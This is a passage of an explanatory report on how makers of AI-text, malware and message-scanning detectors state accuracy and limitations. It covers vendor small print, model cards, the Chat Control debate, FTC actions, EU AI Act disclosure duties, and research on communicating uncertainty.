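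Both companies' base-rate arithmetic is correct, but buyers have more reason to be sceptical of what each says about its own product. ForAllSecure, which makes a fuzzing tool, claims that fuzzing has no false positives, although a crash in a test set-up may be impossible to cause in the finished product. Endgame, which sold a learned malware detector, claimed that well-built ones need far fewer updates than signatures do. That is hard to reconcile with the Android detector that missed half of all malware within three years.

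### Headlines and small print

Pangram's *AI detection for educators* advertises 99.98% accuracy and invites teachers to "Grade with certainty". Further down the page, the company advises against using a result as the sole basis for academic penalties. Turnitin puts its assurance and its warning on separate pages. *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* says that when the company reports AI writing, "we're very sure there is". *Using the AI Writing Report* warns that the detector can misidentify both human and AI text, and that a score alone shouldn't lead to action against a student.

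A maker's headline claim and its small print can both be true, because rare errors still affect some people. But teachers need the small print to interpret a score. Turnitin requires at least 300 words of prose and doesn't claim to detect AI use reliably in poetry, scripts, code or bullet points. It shows an asterisk instead of any score from 1% to 19%, because false positives are more common in that range. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* says the score seems to have a margin of error of 15 percentage points, so a score of 50 could be anything from 35 to 65.

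Percentage scores mean different things in different detectors. Turnitin's score is the share of the text that its detector classifies as AI-written. Spero (2025), in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI*, explained that a Pangram score of 99% meant the company was 99% confident that AI had written some part of the text. A teacher who didn't know this could accuse a student of generating a whole essay because of one paragraph.

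Headline error rates may also cover only one of a detector's labels. GPTZero and Pangram can label an essay "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". Isley and colleagues found low false-positive rates for the "AI" label on essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram's rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" as a sign of AI use. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" and accepted low-confidence results. The low rates therefore don't apply to a student whose teacher acts on a "mixed" label.

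Vendors sometimes misinterpret their own figures. Turnitin's product chief, Annie Chechitelli, gave a false-positive rate of around 4% for single sentences and explained it as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. A false-positive rate is actually the share of human-written sentences that the detector highlights. Suppose a class hands in 9,000 human sentences and 1,000 AI sentences. At a 4% rate, the detector highlights 360 of the human sentences, so even if it also highlights every AI sentence, 26% of the highlighted sentences are human.

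Another mistake is to treat repeated flags on one student's work as independent evidence. *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?* (Spero, 2025) gives Pangram's error rate as 1 in 10,000 and describes the odds of several mistakes about one student as "miniscule". If mistakes were independent, the chance of one on each of two essays would be 1 in 100 million. But a student's essays share a style. If the detector misreads that style once, it may well do so again, so the second flag adds little evidence.

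An outside test of Pangram 4 supported its advertised false-positive rate but not its advertised detection rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran the detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI text, and it flagged 2. This fits the advertised rate of one in 24,000, though the true rate could still be around one in 3,000. The detector caught 70.8% of the AI text in a set of non-English texts, compared with the advertised 99.66%.

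The most useful caveats describe what to do after a detector flags a text. Spero recommends looking for other evidence, such as drafts. He borrows a comparison with metal detectors, whose alarms lead to a search and not straight to prison. The comparison is only partly fair, because a teacher may find nothing that settles the question, whereas a guard can find the belt buckle that set off the alarm.

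Institutions seem to use this advice more reliably than individuals do. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* quotes Turnitin's disclaimer as a reason a score can't support punishment. Yet instructors at Washington State University brought formal charges based on scores alone. Attack of the Fanboy retells an unverified account from September 2026 in which a master's student offered months of notes, drafts and version history. The supervisor allegedly replied that version history couldn't rule out AI use.

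### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. A model card gives the intended uses, the decision thresholds, and test results for separate groups and conditions. It also lists uses the developer didn't intend, an idea that came from warning labels on food and toys. One suggested warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

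Reporting results separately for each group can reveal that a detector relies on a shortcut. A row for malware from the official store would have revealed the shortcut in the invented company's app detector, if the developers had thought to test that group.

Many developers leave the limitations section out of their model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. As of October 2022, 74.3% of cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. Only about 30% of all limitations sections discussed problems with the data, so roughly one card in twenty had a limitations section that did so. The researchers searched for keywords, so they may have missed limits described elsewhere. Academic authors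 are hardly more forthcoming. The two reviews of security papers found that authors discussed only 22% and 15.7% of the pitfalls in their own work.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found similar results in *AI Transparency Atlas*, a smaller and newer check of 100 Hugging Face cards. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The cards also used 97 different headings for information about how to use a model, which makes them hard to compare.

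Liang and colleagues tested the effect of model cards by writing detailed ones for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that anyone used the models more carefully.

Some detector makers do publish detailed cards. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, give false-positive rates for many kinds of human writing, including these:

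| Human texts | Number tested | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing in English | 62,971 | 0.02% |
| Poetry | 12,769 | 0.49% |
| Academic writing, machine-translated | 600 | 0.17% |
| Essays by non-native speakers | 91 | 0% |

A reader can learn much more from this breakdown than from "99.98%". The detector wrongly flags poems about 25 times as often as academic writing. The number of texts matters too, because 0.17% of 600 is a single text, and zero errors in 91 essays is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. Those 91 essays come from the 2023 TOEFL study, and anyone can download them. Masrour and colleagues caution that developers can easily train on a public benchmark, so scores on it soon become unreliable. They don't identify which of the other rows came from sources they also used in training.

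### Scientists' letters on message scanning

Scientists have also written to lawmakers about detectors that might scan private messages. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material and grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, more than 600 experts from 34 countries signed an open letter against the current version in December 2026, the fifth such letter since July 2023.

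The letters' argument about errors depends on what the services search for. To find known images, a service compares each picture's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of those images. To find new images or grooming, it needs a learned detector. The signatories doubt that the fingerprints are as precise as their makers claim, and they argue that nobody can build a detector for new material or grooming with error rates below a few percent.

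This is the base-rate problem on a very large scale. If people sent a billion harmless messages a day (an invented figure), a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 10 million false alarms daily.

Supporters reply that critics predicted the same flood of false alarms before services began scanning for known images. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection wrote that this "false positive apocalypse has never materialized", and asked what evidence supported the scientists' estimate of millions of errors a day. Experience with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprinting tool, is good evidence about matching known images but much weaker evidence about detectors that have to interpret a conversation. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against abuse images, also argues that the problem is too large for searches limited to individual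 suspects.

An alarm can also mislead by pointing to the wrong person. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked their accounts and posted abuse material. Prosecutors still had to read every referral. A lower error rate might not have prevented these referrals, since the detectors may have been right about the images.

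The law remained unsettled in early December 2026. In October 2025, Denmark, which then chaired the talks among member states, proposed dropping mandatory scanning. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, Denmark cited concerns including the technology's reliability. The letters may have contributed, though privacy and security objections were also strong. A temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning by services lapsed on 3 April 2026, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported its revival in July.

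*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the state of the law and the negotiations on 1 December. The temporary law runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiators had provisionally left such messages out of the permanent law too. They still disagreed about whether services may search for new material and grooming, and whether a judge must first approve a search of specific users. In September they were also still arguing about orders to scan, according to netzpolitik.org's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

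### When a claim goes further than the evidence

Regulators can act when a seller makes false claims about a detector's accuracy. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of deceiving customers about its detector of AI-written text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing. Workado had also claimed that it trained the model on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model could effectively classify only academic writing, so most customers were using it on writing unlike its training data.

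Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not claim that a detector is effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It also has to keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports a year later and annually for the next three years.

The FTC brought a similar case in November 2024 against Evolv, whose school scanners the previous section described. It accused Evolv of falsely claiming that the scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless belongings. In October 2022, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. According to the FTC, the school then changed the sensitivity setting, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect, how often they raise false alarms,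 and how they compare with metal detectors. It also let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

Both cases came after customers had paid for the products and relied on them. The orders stop two companies from repeating unsupported claims, but a company can obey such an order by saying very little about its detector's limits.

### What the EU AI Act will require

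The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to disclose their limits. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the accuracy users can expect and the known circumstances that could change it, along with results for particular groups of people where appropriate. Article 15 requires the maker to declare the accuracy figures and how it measured them. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and override it. It also names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of it.

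The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for detectors or require makers to state a base rate. It also leaves out many of the detectors in earlier sections, such as spam filters and ordinary malware detectors, because they aren't normally high-risk. Police face recognition and software that watches for cheating during exams are high-risk, but it's less clear whether a detector used on coursework is. For some face-recognition systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police. This check would not have helped Robert Williams much if both people had seen only the blurred video.

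These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. No one yet knows whether the required instructions will change how people respond to alarms.

### Do people understand and use what they are told?

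People reason better about alarms when they see counts instead of percentages. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The doctors got 10% of the problems right when the information came as percentages and 46% right when it came as numbers of patients. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 papers and found that counts raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%. Most people still get the answer wrong even with counts, so a seller should state the final result instead of leaving users to calculate it.

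Words convey probability less precisely than numbers. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested such phrases in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numbers to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

Sellers may fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, using facts such as unemployment figures. Trust fell only slightly when the researchers gave a numerical range. It fell mainly when they said vaguely that a figure was uncertain. People may react differently to uncertainty about a product they are thinking of buying.

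Even a clear warning has no effect if nobody reads it. In 2008, Serge Egelman and colleagues sent volunteers fake phishing messages and tested different browser warnings. Among people shown a warning that blocked the page and forced a choice, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded a warning that merely appeared beside the page. A disclaimer on a help page is even easier to miss.

Repetition weakens blocking warnings too. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains and found that visual processing of a warning dropped sharply the second time they saw it. But in Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's (2013) study of more than 25 million browser warnings, users clicked past fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which often have a harmless cause, and 33% of Firefox's, which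 were harder to dismiss. Both the design and the number of false alarms probably matter.

A language model can put a warning in the answer itself. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from a supposed AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

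A model's hedges help only if it uses them when it is likely to be wrong. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted. When models were asked to state their confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. A security assistant that hedged every alarm in the same words would soon be as easy to ignore as any other repeated warning.

### Rewriting "98% accurate"

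Suppose a company sells a "98% accurate" detector of AI-written text to Dr Shah, who runs a history course and receives 1,000 essays a year. All these figures are assumed. If the company tested equal numbers of human and AI essays, the percentage of human essays wrongly flagged and the percentage of AI essays missed add up to 4%. The detector could therefore wrongly flag anywhere from 0% to 4% of human essays. If 950 of the essays Dr Shah receives are human, that would be 0 to 38 false flags.

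So the company has to give both rates. Say that each is 2%, and that 50 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written. The detector then flags 49 of those 50, as well as 19 of the 950 human essays. The company could write:

> If 50 of the 1,000 essays in a year are AI-written, there should be about 68 flags, about 49 on AI-written essays and 19 on students' own work. If only 10 are AI-written, there should be about 10 correct flags and 20 wrong ones. We have not tested essays under 300 words, translated essays, essays corrected by grammar software, or essays by students writing in a second language. If an essay is flagged, you can ask the student to talk you through it and look at drafts or version history. A flag should not be the only evidence for a charge.

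The notice should appear with each flag, because Dr Shah may never open the help page. She also needs a way to check the assumed base rate, for example by comparing her flags over a term with what she learned from talking to students. The company can test the wording by showing it to a few teachers and asking how many of the 68 flagged essays are probably students' own work. If any of them answer "2%", they have confused the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, and the company should rewrite the notice.
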